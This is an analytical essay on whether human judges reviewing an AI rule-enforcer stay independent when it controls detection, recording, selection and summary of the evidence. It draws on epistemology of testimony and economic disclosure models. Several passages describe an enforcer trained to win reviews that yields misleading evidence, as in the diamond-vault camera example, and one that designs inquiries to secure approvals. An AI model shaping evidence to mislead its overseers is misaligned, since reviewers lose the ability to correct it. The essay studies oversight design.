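# When human judges must rely on an AI enforcer's own evidence

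## An AI enforcer, its human judges and the evidence between them

An AI enforcer is an AI system that detects breaches of a set of rules and acts against them without waiting for a person to approve each act. Several writers who propose such systems add a body that can review what the enforcer does, most familiarly a panel of human judges. This resembles the arrangement between police and courts, but a court usually hears from people other than the police, while the judges of an AI enforcer may know only what it has detected, stored, selected and described. That difference may prove serious, because the judges' separation from the enforcer would then be nominal. Nobody could dismiss them for ruling against it, but they could make no finding of fact that it had not supplied.

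Lawyers and AI researchers offer four main remedies. Independent fact-finding gives judges their own means of obtaining evidence. In adversarial presentation, opposing parties each gather evidence and argue it before a judge, who decides. A disclosure duty requires the enforcer's side to hand over relevant material, including material that hurts its case. Rival auditors are AI systems that check the enforcer's conduct and are built or run by someone other than its operator.

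### The framework and its enforcer

The most ambitious use for an AI enforcer is to maintain a pluralist framework, in which communities follow a few shared rules, such as a right to leave, and otherwise live as they choose. The idea of such a framework goes back to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He thought that no single society could suit everybody, and that the best possible utopia was a framework in which people could start, join and leave communities. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) notes that communities within this laissez-faire framework need not be laissez-faire themselves.

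In Nozick's sketch, one central authority both enforces and adjudicates. It stops communities from invading one another and settles conflicts that they cannot settle peacefully. It also enforces each person's right to leave, which he saw was difficult because a leaver may owe the community for an education, be abandoning a family, or be fleeing punishment. He asked how anyone would ensure that the authority "does, and does only, what it is supposed to do", but set the question aside because he had nothing to add to the existing literature on checks and balances.

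American blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a similar world under a body called UniGov. A resident who wants to leave her community can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. If the community uses the slightest coercion to keep her, "UniGov burns their city and salts their field." The penalty depends on whether anyone coerced her, but Alexander's account of the right to leave includes no court to decide that.

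Later writers give the job of enforcement to an AI. Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes an artificial superintelligence that would act only to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences. It would have to observe the world closely enough to anticipate these threats, so the enforcer would also be the main source of evidence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how long such an arrangement might last. They assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. Powers that disagree could then design AI systems to embody a compromise between them, and arm those systems to enforce it. If most of the world's economic and military power backed the resulting institution, it could pursue its aims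 for millions of years. They think it would have the resources to assign an AI system to watch each person, though far less surveillance would be enough. Any flaw in how the institution establishes facts could last as long as the institution itself.

AI enforcers with narrower roles are closer to being in use. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents that look for tax evasion or issue traffic citations from camera footage, and predicts that such agents may eventually decide for themselves which laws to enforce and against whom.

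### Who is to judge it

Neyman expects disputes over what the enforcer's mandate means, and suggests that a panel of humans, AIs or AI-assisted humans interpret it much as courts interpret statutes. He also mentions dividing the work so that one system decides what to do, another verifies that the decision falls within the mandate, and another carries it out. Both suggestions deal with the scope of the enforcer's powers, but he does not specify who would tell the panel what had happened.

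Designs for governing present-day AI agents divide the work in other ways. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents make the operating rules, software executes them and humans adjudicate. The humans also set the thresholds for freezing an agent, so that agents do not control the rules used to evaluate them. But the human branch acts on detection signals, and if it fails to respond, software halts the suspect activity by itself. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) puts continuous monitoring, and forensic analysis after a breach, inside the human-governed layer. At least on paper, that gives the human judges some investigative tools of their own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead combines the work of police, courts and regulators in one layer of software, which compares the attestations of the parties to each transaction and revokes an agent's authority. A responsible person remains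 legally accountable.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that advanced AI could serve as a "mutually trusted arbiter" of questions that are otherwise hard to resolve. If every party trusted the system that much, human judges would add little except delay. But a community that the enforcer uses force against will want reasons to trust it that don't depend on its own claims.

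### Why legal systems keep judging apart from enforcing

An official who has used force has already concluded that force was right. If he also reviews the decision, his reputation is at stake and he relies on the same picture of events that led him to act. Legal systems therefore give the review to someone who took no part, and give the person subjected to force a chance to respond. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, opens with James Madison's point that the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". Courts are one way to do the latter.

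Review also affects officers before they act, because an officer who expects a judge to examine his grounds has a reason to act only on grounds he can show. This holds only while the judge can tell good grounds from bad. Judges' separation from enforcement keeps them impartial, but it also means they did not see the event or follow the investigation, so somebody has to bring them the facts.

Judges can have two kinds of independence. Institutional independence concerns appointment, pay and tenure. The United States Constitution, for instance, lets federal judges serve during good behaviour and forbids Congress to cut their pay in office. Independence about the facts means being able to learn what happened through a route that the party under review does not control. A judge can have full institutional independence and still have no independence about the facts. *Administrative Law's Fourth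 Settlement* (2026), on American courts and government agencies that use AI, gives an example. If courts demand an explanation for each AI-assisted decision, they may verify only that the agency "can tell a good story about the system's outputs". The paper discusses an alternative, deference to audit, in which courts ask whether the agency subjected its AI systems to scrutiny and documentation, not whether the reasoning was correct. Judges can answer that question, but they do so from an audit file and therefore depend on whoever compiled it.

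### The gate case

An invented case shows where the two kinds of independence differ. An AI enforcer takes control of a settlement's gates. In its report, it gives the reason that the settlement was keeping residents from leaving, which the framework forbids. The settlement's council denies this. Human judges, whom the enforcer neither appoints nor pays, must decide whether the council gets its gates back. They receive a 40-page summary of 2 million logged items.

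Each page represents 50,000 items. A judge who spent ten seconds on every item would need about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years. The council has no access to the log, so the judges receive its denial without supporting evidence.

The judges can still decide many questions. They can decide whether closing a gate at night breaches the right to leave, and whether the settlement may hold a resident who owes it for his training or who awaits punishment, which are Nozick's hard cases. They can also decide whether seizing the gates was proportionate to the facts in the summary. But if the council's case is simply that nobody has tried to leave and failed, none of these rulings addresses it.

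### Four stages of evidence

Evidence of an event passes through four stages before it reaches the judges: detection, recording, selection and summary. These stages determine what the enforcer notices, what it stores, which stored items go before the judges, and how the enforcer describes them.

Suppose the enforcer has cameras at the gates and reads messages on the settlement's network. The cameras will record a guard turning a family back, but they will miss a threat made in a kitchen, or the sick child who was the family's real reason for turning round. A system may mistake a quarantine for captivity by accident, or because it was designed with a lower alarm threshold for settlements already under suspicion. The judges can ask where the sensors were, what counted as an alarm and how often past alarms proved false, but they can't ask about an event that no sensor registered, because the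 log doesn't show that anything is missing.

Outsiders who try to do their own detecting have limited access to the evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to identify how people outside AI companies could spot AI systems operating beyond human control. It lists 12 observable traces, but outsiders can't see many of the most diagnostic ones, such as a model's telemetry and internal logs. It rates one trace, unexpected external connections or copying across infrastructure, as hardly feasible to detect from outside but highly feasible with a regulator's right of access. These ratings are expert judgement, as the scheme had not been tested against real incidents when it was published in June 2026. They suggest that, for the judges, a legal right of access may matter as much as technical skill.

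Evidence can also be lost through more ordinary problems with recording. The enforcer may keep an alert but discard the hour of video before it, or a faulty clock may show the gate closing before the family arrived when it closed afterward. A retention rule that deletes uneventful footage will also delete footage of people walking out freely, whether or not its designer intended that. The judges can ask for the retention rule and for proof that nobody has altered the files since they were recorded. They can't recover what the enforcer never stored. A gate register kept by the settlement could fill some of the gaps, but the enforcer now controls the gatehouse.

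*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design for companies that run AI agents. At present, one action by an agent may leave four separate audit records, from the firewall, the identity provider, the device check and the data check, each with only part of the context. The design replaces them with a single record that the deciding software produces and the enforcing components annotate. A single record is easier to follow, but four logs from different sources can contradict one another, and a contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a reader who was not present can see.

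The enforcer has already taken the gates when it selects evidence for the judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns language models that grade work, warns that a model that has reached a verdict gathers facts selectively to support it. This is one reason the paper's design has a separate "examiner" compile the record and bars it from scoring anything. The other roles must still argue from that record, so they can't use anything the examiner leaves out.

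The gate judges can demand the items behind any sentence in the summary, as well as a random sample of the log. If they check 300 random items and find none false, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the items are false. In a log of about two million items, that could still mean nearly 20,000 false ones. Omissions are even harder to catch. If 20 items in the log show residents leaving freely in the disputed week, a sample of 300 has only about a three in a thousand chance of including any of them. The judges could instead order the enforcer to produce all the evidence against it, but the enforcer would then decide which items count as such evidence.

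A summary can mislead even when every item in it is genuine and fairly selected. "Guards prevented eleven people from leaving" and "eleven people turned back after speaking to guards" may describe the same footage. Finnveden and colleagues discuss this problem for an institution that restarts a stored AI judge to rule on a new situation, where different accounts of the situation "could lead to different judgments". They propose starting many copies of the judge, giving each a different summary with the evidence in a different order, and letting the copies compare views. A human judge can't be copied, but a court could commission several summaries and see whether its ruling changes with the wording. It could also check a word like "prevented" against the footage. Neither step would reveal an omission in the log on which all the summaries are based.

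### What can stand in for direct evidence

No AI enforcer of a pluralist framework exists, so nobody has measured how often its evidence would fail at any stage. The most closely related designs mostly concern who holds which power. There appears to be little direct research on where the judges get their facts, though more may well exist, since the subject falls between law, philosophy and computer science. The useful evidence comes from related cases: formal models, experiments with human judges, audits, review bodies, criminal courts and one recent investigation of AI agents.

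None of these fits the gate case exactly. An experimenter knows the right answer and can score the judge against it, which nobody can do for the gates. A defendant in a criminal trial can often give his own account of the disputed event, and a breath-testing machine does not choose whom to arrest. How well a result applies to the gates depends mostly on how many of the four stages the party under review controlled, and on whether anyone else had evidence that the judges could obtain.

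## The argument that the separation becomes nominal, and the replies

Even judges who are independent of the enforcer may have no way to discover that it seized the gates by mistake.

1. Whether the seizure was right depends on what happened at the settlement.
2. The judges learn what happened only through the enforcer, which detects, records, selects and summarises the evidence.
3. The enforcer's own conduct is what the judges are reviewing.
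4. Therefore, if the enforcer acted on a mistake about what happened, and its evidence contains the same mistake, the judges cannot correct it.

The conclusion applies only to mistakes that also appear in the evidence. Judges who watch the footage can still catch a summary that misdescribes it. But an enforcer acts on its own evidence, so a mistake in detection will usually appear there too. If its software misread a quarantine as captivity, that misreading caused the seizure and is now recorded in the log as the justification for it.

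Few people would deny that rulings depend on facts. The legal scholar Scott Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, suggests that every legal decision may involve some judgment about how the world is. The judges' job is to review the enforcer, so their source of evidence is also the party under review. This matters because a court that takes rainfall figures from a weather bureau also relies on one source, but the bureau isn't defending itself. The argument depends most on the premise that the judges have no other way to learn the facts. That premise is about a particular arrangement, and one resident with a dated photograph of people walking out could make it false.

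### Believing on another's word

The philosopher John Hardwig gave an influential account of this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He describes a layperson, B, who believes a claim because an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. B has no evidence for the claim itself, only good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig thinks this can make B's belief rational. But the case for the claim does not get stronger when B learns that A has evidence, and any chain of such appeals must end with someone who has the evidence.

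In the gates example, B is a judge, A is the enforcer, and the claim is that guards kept residents from leaving. The judge's reasons for believing this would be about the enforcer: who built it, how it performed in tests, and how often its alarms are false. If she consults a second specialist about the enforcer, she has, in Hardwig's words, "only extended and refined this reliance".

Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse to defer when the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or will not admit a mistake. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument themselves. An enforcer defending its own seizure seems to fall under this exception. But the exception only gives the judge a reason for doubt, and the court must still decide who controls the gates. A judge who remains in doubt must rule against whichever side bears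 the burden of proof. That ruling could return the gates to the council even though residents really were captive, or leave them with the enforcer even though nobody was.

In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig called this kind of trust at least partially blind, then simply blind. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman thought this too pessimistic. In *Experts* (2001), he agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, but says she may have her own reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than another's.

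Brewer doubts that lay judges often have such reasons. He imagines asking a dozen non-mathematicians to hear both sides and then decide whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He argues that courts do something disturbingly close to this when lay judges and juries choose between scientific witnesses. Because they don't understand the aims and methods of science, they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour, and their choice is "epistemically arbitrary". Rulings that rely heavily on such a choice are often not legally justified, since they breach a norm that Brewer calls intellectual due process.

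For Brewer, a judge who defers without that understanding has no adequate reason of her own. Goldman would allow that she has one if it rests on more than the expert's word. A judge who trusts the enforcer because its operator supplied a chart of its accuracy has little reason that either would accept. Scientific training would answer much of Brewer's complaint, if judges used it. Erica Beecher-Monas argues that many American judges neglect the scientific part of their duty to screen expert evidence, and so admit baseless evidence and exclude sound evidence. But even a judge who fully understood the enforcer's code would not know from it whether anyone had tried to leave.

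### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts when she has no opinions in their field that she can rely on. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out from others whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

The gate judges are more like this juror than like Brewer's amateurs judging a proof. As *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* observes, a novice can either settle the issue herself or assess the people who testify, and Goldman took the second course because experts' training gives them an advantage. At the gates the first course could work, because nobody needs training to see whether people are walking out, but the judges were somewhere else. Goldman's example of a claim that becomes easier to check with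 time is an eclipse forecast for 2130, which anyone in the right town can verify on the day. The enforcer's claim has become harder to check, since anyone at the gate could have checked it during the disputed week and hardly anyone can now.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

A novice who cannot follow the details may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, and warns that a quick, smooth delivery may reflect only coaching. At the gates it would mostly be a sign of who has the log, because the enforcer can answer any point with one of two million items and the council has none to cite.

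**Agreement from others.** Suppose that two sources, X and Y, both report a claim H. The strength of their joint report is the product of two ratios:

P(X reports H | H true) / P(X reports H | H false) × P(Y reports H | X reports H, H true) / P(Y reports H | X reports H, H false)

The first ratio measures how much evidence X's report provides, and the second measures how much Y's report adds. The second ratio equals 1 if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

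Suppose the enforcer reports captivity in 90% of the settlements where it exists and in 10% of those where it does not. Its report then multiplies the odds of captivity by nine, so judges who began at even odds should be 90% confident. If a second system with the same error rates, using its own cameras and making its errors independently, also reported captivity, their confidence should rise to almost 99%. If the second system instead read the enforcer's log and endorsed 95% of its findings, true or false, its agreement should leave them at 90%, and so should the agreement of ten such systems. A system that reads the same log adds evidence only if it sometimes detects the enforcer's errors, for instance by comparing the timestamps with the length of the shadows.

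A laboratory could certify that the enforcer correctly classifies staged scenes of people leaving and people turning back. That is useful if the laboratory knew the right answers independently, but it measures the enforcer's general competence. The judges must decide what happened during one week at one settlement, perhaps under a quarantine that no staged scene included.

Goldman thinks experts' interests and biases are often among the easier things for a novice to discover. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Interests can distort sincere opinions as well as motivate lies. The council clearly wants its gates back. The AI system's operator may lose a contract if judges overturn the system's seizures, and developers who train the system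 to win reviews may give it a similar bias. Because there are interests on both sides, the judges have a reason to discount both accounts but little help in choosing between them.

Track records may be the novice's best evidence, in Goldman's view, because a claim that only an expert could make at first may later become one that anybody can check. The enforcer's earlier seizures could be checked this way. If residents had been captive, some should walk out soon after the gates open, and a clerk could count them. A record showing that judges had upheld 98% of past seizures would be worth far less. If those judges also relied on the enforcer's evidence, the figure would measure only how often they believed it.

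### Reports that look right whatever has happened

The enforcer's evidence might be wrong by accident, but it might also look right when it is wrong, even if the system's internal state contains the correct answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, uses an AI safety thought experiment to explain why. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the locks and other devices, and people judge its plans by watching a camera feed. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the feed looks exactly as it should.

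The system has to predict the effects of its actions to choose between them, so its internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The report calls such information latent knowledge. People could train a second component, a "reporter", to read that internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" But they can grade its answers only when they know the truth. In those cases, a reporter that describes the vault gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so training rewards them equally. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, who then can't tell which reporter is right.

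The report describes, for each of many training methods, a conceivable case in which the method fails. These are deliberately worst cases, so the report shows that such failures are possible but does not estimate how often real systems would behave this way.

At the settlement, the enforcer now runs the gatehouse and the cameras, much as the imagined system runs the vault. If its developers rewarded it whenever judges upheld a seizure, they rewarded it for producing evidence that persuades judges, which may not show what happened. The enforcer could learn to give misleading evidence without anything like an intention to deceive. In the strategic disclosure that economists model, by contrast, an informant chooses what to reveal in order to influence the decision. Questioning the enforcer more closely would not solve the problem, because its answers would come from the same training. Adding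 cameras would make a false picture harder to maintain only if someone other than the enforcer ran them.

### All courts depend on police and experts

One reply is that courts have always relied on other people's word, and few people call their independence nominal for that reason. Hardwig himself describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was reached. If relying on others were enough to make a judgment worthless, much of science would be worthless. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whose views Goldman discusses, go further. They hold that a hearer may accept what a speaker asserts unless she has stronger reasons not to, even if she knows nothing about the speaker.

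This reply defeats a careless version of the argument, on which any dependence destroys independence, but not the version above. A default in favour of believing people cannot settle a case when the enforcer and the council contradict each other. Goldman makes the same point about conflicting experts. The physicists also had a safeguard that the gate judges lack. One of the 99 authors expected another group to produce considerably better results within three years using another technique, but nobody can repeat the disputed week. Criminal courts cannot repeat events either, but they can usually hear the defendant, the neighbours or an expert for the defence.

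Courts might also rely on a whole profession instead of one witness. Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, proposes that they ask whether the scientific community believes a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. The gate judges could use this rule to learn how often a type of camera misreads a crowd, but not why a particular family turned back one evening, because no scientific community has a view on that.

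### A more reliable system deserves more deference

A better reply starts from the enforcer's accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for treating some AI systems as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning sources much better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. Under the strongest form of deference, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, users replace their own reasons with the system's verdict. The main support for this view is the track-record argument, which is that if a source reliably outperforms its users, they will tend to be less accurate when they mix their own judgment into its verdict.

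Suppose that 980 of every 1,000 seizures are justified, and that judges relying on their own impressions can tell a justified seizure from a mistaken one 70% of the time. They would reverse 14 of the 20 mistaken seizures, but also 294 of the justified ones. They would do much less damage by upholding every seizure.

But a panel that upholds everything leaves all 20 mistakes in place, even if deference is the most accurate policy available to judges with no outside evidence. Anyone who gives this reply therefore accepts the argument's conclusion and considers the loss tolerable. The reply also depends on the figure of 980, which needs a source. If the enforcer's operator supplied it, the judges are relying on the operator for the accuracy rate as well as on the enforcer for the evidence in each case.

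Lange ultimately rejects preemptionism, the view that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Users may come to think an accurate system infallible, or lose the ability to notice that a whole community has trusted the wrong source. If the system is opaque, they must also give up their own reasons without getting any in return. Lange instead defends the total evidence view, on which the user gives the output heavy weight but considers it alongside her other reasons. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has independent reasons that the output plausibly does not reflect.

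The gate judges could check the first of these conditions by reading test documents to see whether anyone had validated the enforcer on settlements under quarantine. The other conditions are harder to check. Evidence of recurring errors exists only if someone has found past errors, a disagreeing authority needs evidence other than the enforcer's log, and the judges lack independent reasons. Lange's view therefore supports deference much less when judges have no other sources than when they do. Lange also thinks few current AI systems would easily qualify as epistemic authorities, though some closely validated medical imaging systems come near.

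Research on human oversight gives a related reason against simple deference. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) report an account by Sterz and colleagues on which a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she has the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks (epistemic access), control over her own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Judges who can order the return of the gates have causal power, and if they are alert and conscientious, they also meet the last two requirements. But they lack epistemic access, and on this account meeting the other three requirements does not make up for that.

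Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people's ability to intervene depends on understanding when to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for harm they are unable to prevent. Judges who rely on an AI enforcer's own evidence could give the public a similar illusion, because their rulings would look like independent findings.

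Checking evidence also takes time. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective, even though they had the students' answers and a model solution. Judges short of both time and evidence will be tempted to accept the enforcer's summary. Experiments on over-reliance test how readily people accept machine advice.

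### Coherence, the law and the remedy

Another reply is that judges can test an account without outside facts by checking whether it is consistent. For instance, they can check whether a guard is recorded in two places at once. Such checks catch careless errors and make fabrication harder, because every false item has to fit all the others. But they can't show which of two accounts is true when both fit the evidence equally well, and captivity and quarantine may both fit every item in the log.

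Agreement among the items is also weaker evidence when one system produced them all, because a single mistake may run through every item. Matching stories from two strangers are more convincing because the strangers could have given different accounts. A more capable enforcer would probably produce more coherent evidence whether or not its account was true, so the test could grow weaker as the enforcer improved. The best coherence checks use something the enforcer does not control, such as the position of the sun, and so rely on a small piece of independent evidence.

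The strongest practical reply is that the judges still control the law and the remedy. They interpret the right to leave, and they can also put the burden of proof on the enforcer and refuse to count evidence the council had no chance to inspect. That would give the enforcer's operator a strong reason to let others keep records.

However, a burden of proof only determines which side bears the mistakes. If the judges return the gates whenever the enforcer is the only source, they will return some to real captors. Control over the remedy does more when the judges use it to gather evidence that doesn't come from the enforcer. They could place the gates under a neutral keeper for two weeks, guarantee a safe place to go for anyone who leaves, and send their own clerk to count the people who do. Many departures on the first morning would support the enforcer, while an absence of departures would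 support the council only weakly, since frightened residents may stay where they are.

### A test for partial and total dependence

Judges may depend on the enforcer more for some disputed facts than for others, so a test should take one fact at a time. Suppose the ruling depends on a finding, for example that guards kept residents in, which is false but supported by the enforcer's evidence. Before ruling, would the judges receive any evidence of the mistake that the enforcer neither produced nor could withhold? If so, their dependence is partial. Otherwise, the separation is nominal for that finding, however secure the judges' jobs are.

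The same test can be stated as a comparison of two probabilities, both based on the same enforcer's evidence against the council. The first is the chance that the judges rule for the council when it is right, and the second is the chance that they do so when it is wrong. If the two are equal, the judges' review does not help distinguish true findings from false ones. The more the first exceeds the second, the more useful it is to have judges who are separate from the enforcer.

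The judges depend only partly on the enforcer's evidence if a clerk can telephone a former resident who left freely in the disputed week. The settlement's paper register does not reduce their dependence while it sits in a gatehouse that the enforcer holds, but it would if the judges could send someone to fetch it. Design documents could show that the enforcer used a lower alarm threshold for this settlement, provided the judges can get the documents directly from the developer. The guard and the family may be the only witnesses to a threat made in a kitchen. If the family still lives under the council's control, the judges need a way to hear them that neither side can block. In every case, the judges need the authority and the time to obtain the evidence before they rule.

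Reversal rates cannot replace this test. A panel that reversed one seizure in ten at random would look independent in the annual figures, but its chance of ruling for the council would be the same whether the council was right or wrong. A panel that upheld every seizure might have checked each one independently, by telephoning the residents, and found that the enforcer was right.

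## Formal models of a judge who depends on an interested informant

Judges who hear only from the enforcer can sometimes still learn the truth. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled an informant who holds evidence that a decision-maker lacks, and have worked out when the informant's behaviour reveals that evidence. They call an informant interested if it favours one decision whatever the facts. An AI enforcer is interested if its operator instructs it to defend its seizures, or if its developers rewarded it in training whenever judges upheld one. More recently, computer scientists have modelled debates between AI systems before a judge much weaker than either.

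### How silence can reveal the evidence

Suppose the gate judges want to know how many residents left freely in the disputed week. They know that the log records the exact number and that each number from zero to four is equally likely. A lower number is better for the enforcer, which can show the log or withhold it but cannot alter it.

If the enforcer always withheld the log, the judges would guess the average, which is two. An enforcer whose log shows zero or one would therefore do better to show it. Once the judges realise this, a withheld log means two, three or four, with an average of three, so an enforcer with a two would show it as well. A withheld log now means three or four, with an average of 3.5, so an enforcer with a three would also show it. Only an enforcer with a four has no reason to show the log, so the judges can infer the number even when the log is withheld.

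Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), derived it for sellers who know how good their products are. It is the most favourable result for judges who depend on an enforcer, because it requires no investigator, opposing party or disclosure duty.

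This argument requires that disclosure costs nothing, and that the judges know what kinds of information the log contains and which way the enforcer's interest runs. They must also treat silence as a sign of unfavourable evidence, since giving a silent enforcer the benefit of the doubt would stop the process at the first step. Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), found that a well-informed and sceptical decision-maker can do as well with one interested party as with full information. If the decision-maker is less sophisticated or less informed, competition between parties can make up the difference, provided their interests are sufficiently opposed.

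### When a record may not exist

An enforcer that presents no evidence can say that the camera was off. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) models this situation with an informant that sometimes has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

Suppose that half of all seizures are lawful, and that the enforcer holds a decisive record in a share q of cases, regardless of whether the seizure was lawful. It shows records that support the seizure and claims to have no others. It is therefore silent about every unlawful seizure and about the lawful ones with no record:

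P(lawful | silence) = ½(1 − q) / (½(1 − q) + ½) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

If 50 of 100 seizures are lawful and the enforcer holds a record 80% of the time, it will be silent about the 50 unlawful seizures and 10 lawful ones. A seizure it is silent about then has a 1/6 probability of being lawful. If it holds a record only 20% of the time, it will be silent about the 50 unlawful seizures and 40 lawful ones, and the probability is 4/9. In that case the judges learn very little from silence, because 4/9 is close to the 1/2 they started with.

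In every 100 seizures, a panel that ruled against the enforcer whenever it was silent would wrongly reverse 10 lawful ones if records were good and 40 if they were poor. A disclosure duty would not improve these figures, even if the enforcer obeyed it perfectly. The judges would see every record, but 20 seizures would have none if records were good and 80 if they were poor. The judges would get half of those wrong, which again makes 10 and 40 errors. Sceptical judges would already have inferred what the enforcer was hiding, so only better records would reduce errors.

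A duty to disclose matters more when the judges begin by trusting the enforcer. Suppose again that 980 of every 1,000 seizures are lawful. If the enforcer has records for 80% of them, a seizure it stays silent about still has a 91% probability of being lawful, so the judges uphold it and all 20 unlawful seizures stand. A disclosure duty would reveal 16 of the 20. With records for only 20% of seizures, it would reveal four. Without the duty, the judges would rule against a silent enforcer only if it held records for about 98% of seizures. An enforcer with a good reputation has little reason to improve its records, because the judges will uphold its seizures anyway.

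The enforcer's retention rule can have the same effect as concealment, so a duty to keep records matters as much as a duty to disclose them. Suppose the rule keeps 80% of the records that support seizures and deletes all the others. If half of seizures are lawful and the enforcer produces no record for one, the probability that it was lawful is again 1/6, but a court cannot order the enforcer to produce a record that has been deleted.

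In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994), Hyun Song Shin considers two opposed parties who may or may not have evidence. When neither produces any, the judge should hold this against the party more likely to have had some. Suppose the enforcer has a decisive record 80% of the time and the council has one 20% of the time, independently of each other. If the seizure was lawful, both are silent only when the enforcer has no record, a 20% chance. If it was unlawful, both are silent only when the council has none, an 80% chance. A judge who starts from even odds and hears nothing from either party should therefore put the probability that the seizure was lawful at 1/5. If the parties' chances of having a record were swapped, it would be 4/5. Judges who apply this rule need a reliable estimate of how often the enforcer's cameras work, and the enforcer's operator may be the only one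 who can supply it.

### An enforcer that designs the inquiry

An enforcer can also influence judges by choosing what to measure, even if it hides no results. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a suspect and must report whatever the investigation finds. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

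In a version of the model with an AI enforcer, only 30 of every 100 seizures are lawful, and the judges approve a seizure if they think it is at least 50% likely to be lawful. They would approve none without an inquiry, and 30 with an inquiry that always found the truth. But the enforcer can design an inquiry that clears all 30 lawful seizures and also 30 of the 70 unlawful ones, for instance with a detector that often mistakes a quarantine for captivity. A cleared seizure is then exactly 50% likely to be lawful, so the judges approve all 60, half of them wrongly.

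No design could win more than 60 approvals, because the judges require at least half of the seizures they approve to be lawful, and only 30 are. In general, if the prior probability p that a seizure is lawful is below the judges' threshold t, the enforcer can obtain approval in at most p/t of cases.

The judges in this example reason correctly and nobody lies to them, but the inquiry does not help them if they consider both kinds of error equally bad. They would wrongly refuse 30 lawful seizures without it, and they wrongly approve 30 unlawful ones with it.

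A higher standard of proof would help. If the judges required 90% certainty, the enforcer could obtain at most 33 approvals, about three of them wrong. However, the judges would have to commit to this standard in advance. A judge who decides each case on its merits would rather approve a seizure that is 60% likely to be lawful than refuse it, and an enforcer that expects this will supply evidence only about that strong.

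The model also assumes that the enforcer cannot change the inquiry after seeing the facts. Software that its developers stopped changing before the dispute could meet this condition better than a human prosecutor does, if the judges can confirm which version was running. Requiring the enforcer to disclose the results would not help the judges, since they already see them. It would help them if someone other than the enforcer chose the detector and its alarm threshold.

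### When an opponent helps

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives a reason for dividing the search for evidence between opposed parties. Suppose one investigator must look for evidence both for and against a decision. Her employer cannot observe her effort, and her pay depends on the decision. If she finds good evidence on both sides, it cancels out, and the decision is the same as if she had found none. Her pay therefore gives her little reason to search thoroughly for both. If two advocates are each rewarded when their own side wins, both have a reason to search, but also a reason to conceal evidence that hurts their side.

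This is an argument against ordering the enforcer to collect the evidence against itself. Even an enforcer with no interest in the outcome might search badly if its training rewarded only the final ruling. The council would search harder, but it can search only the logs it has access to.

Shin went further in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), which compares hearing two opposed parties with having the arbitrator investigate for himself. Even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, he does better by hearing them, because he can assign the burden of proof and then draw conclusions from what each fails to produce. This counts against relying on independent fact-finding alone. But the benefit depends on what the parties know, and a council with no access to the log may know very little.

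Opponents can also affect how informants design their inquiries. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) shows that adding informants, or making their interests less aligned, does not reduce the information a decision-maker receives in the equilibria they study. The result requires that each informant can add to what the others reveal. If informants differ in what they can investigate, competition may not give the decision-maker more information and can sometimes give them less.

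In the example with 60 approvals, a council that could fully investigate the same events would expose all 30 unlawful seizures that the enforcer had cleared, but one that could only rerun the enforcer's detector on the same footage would expose none.

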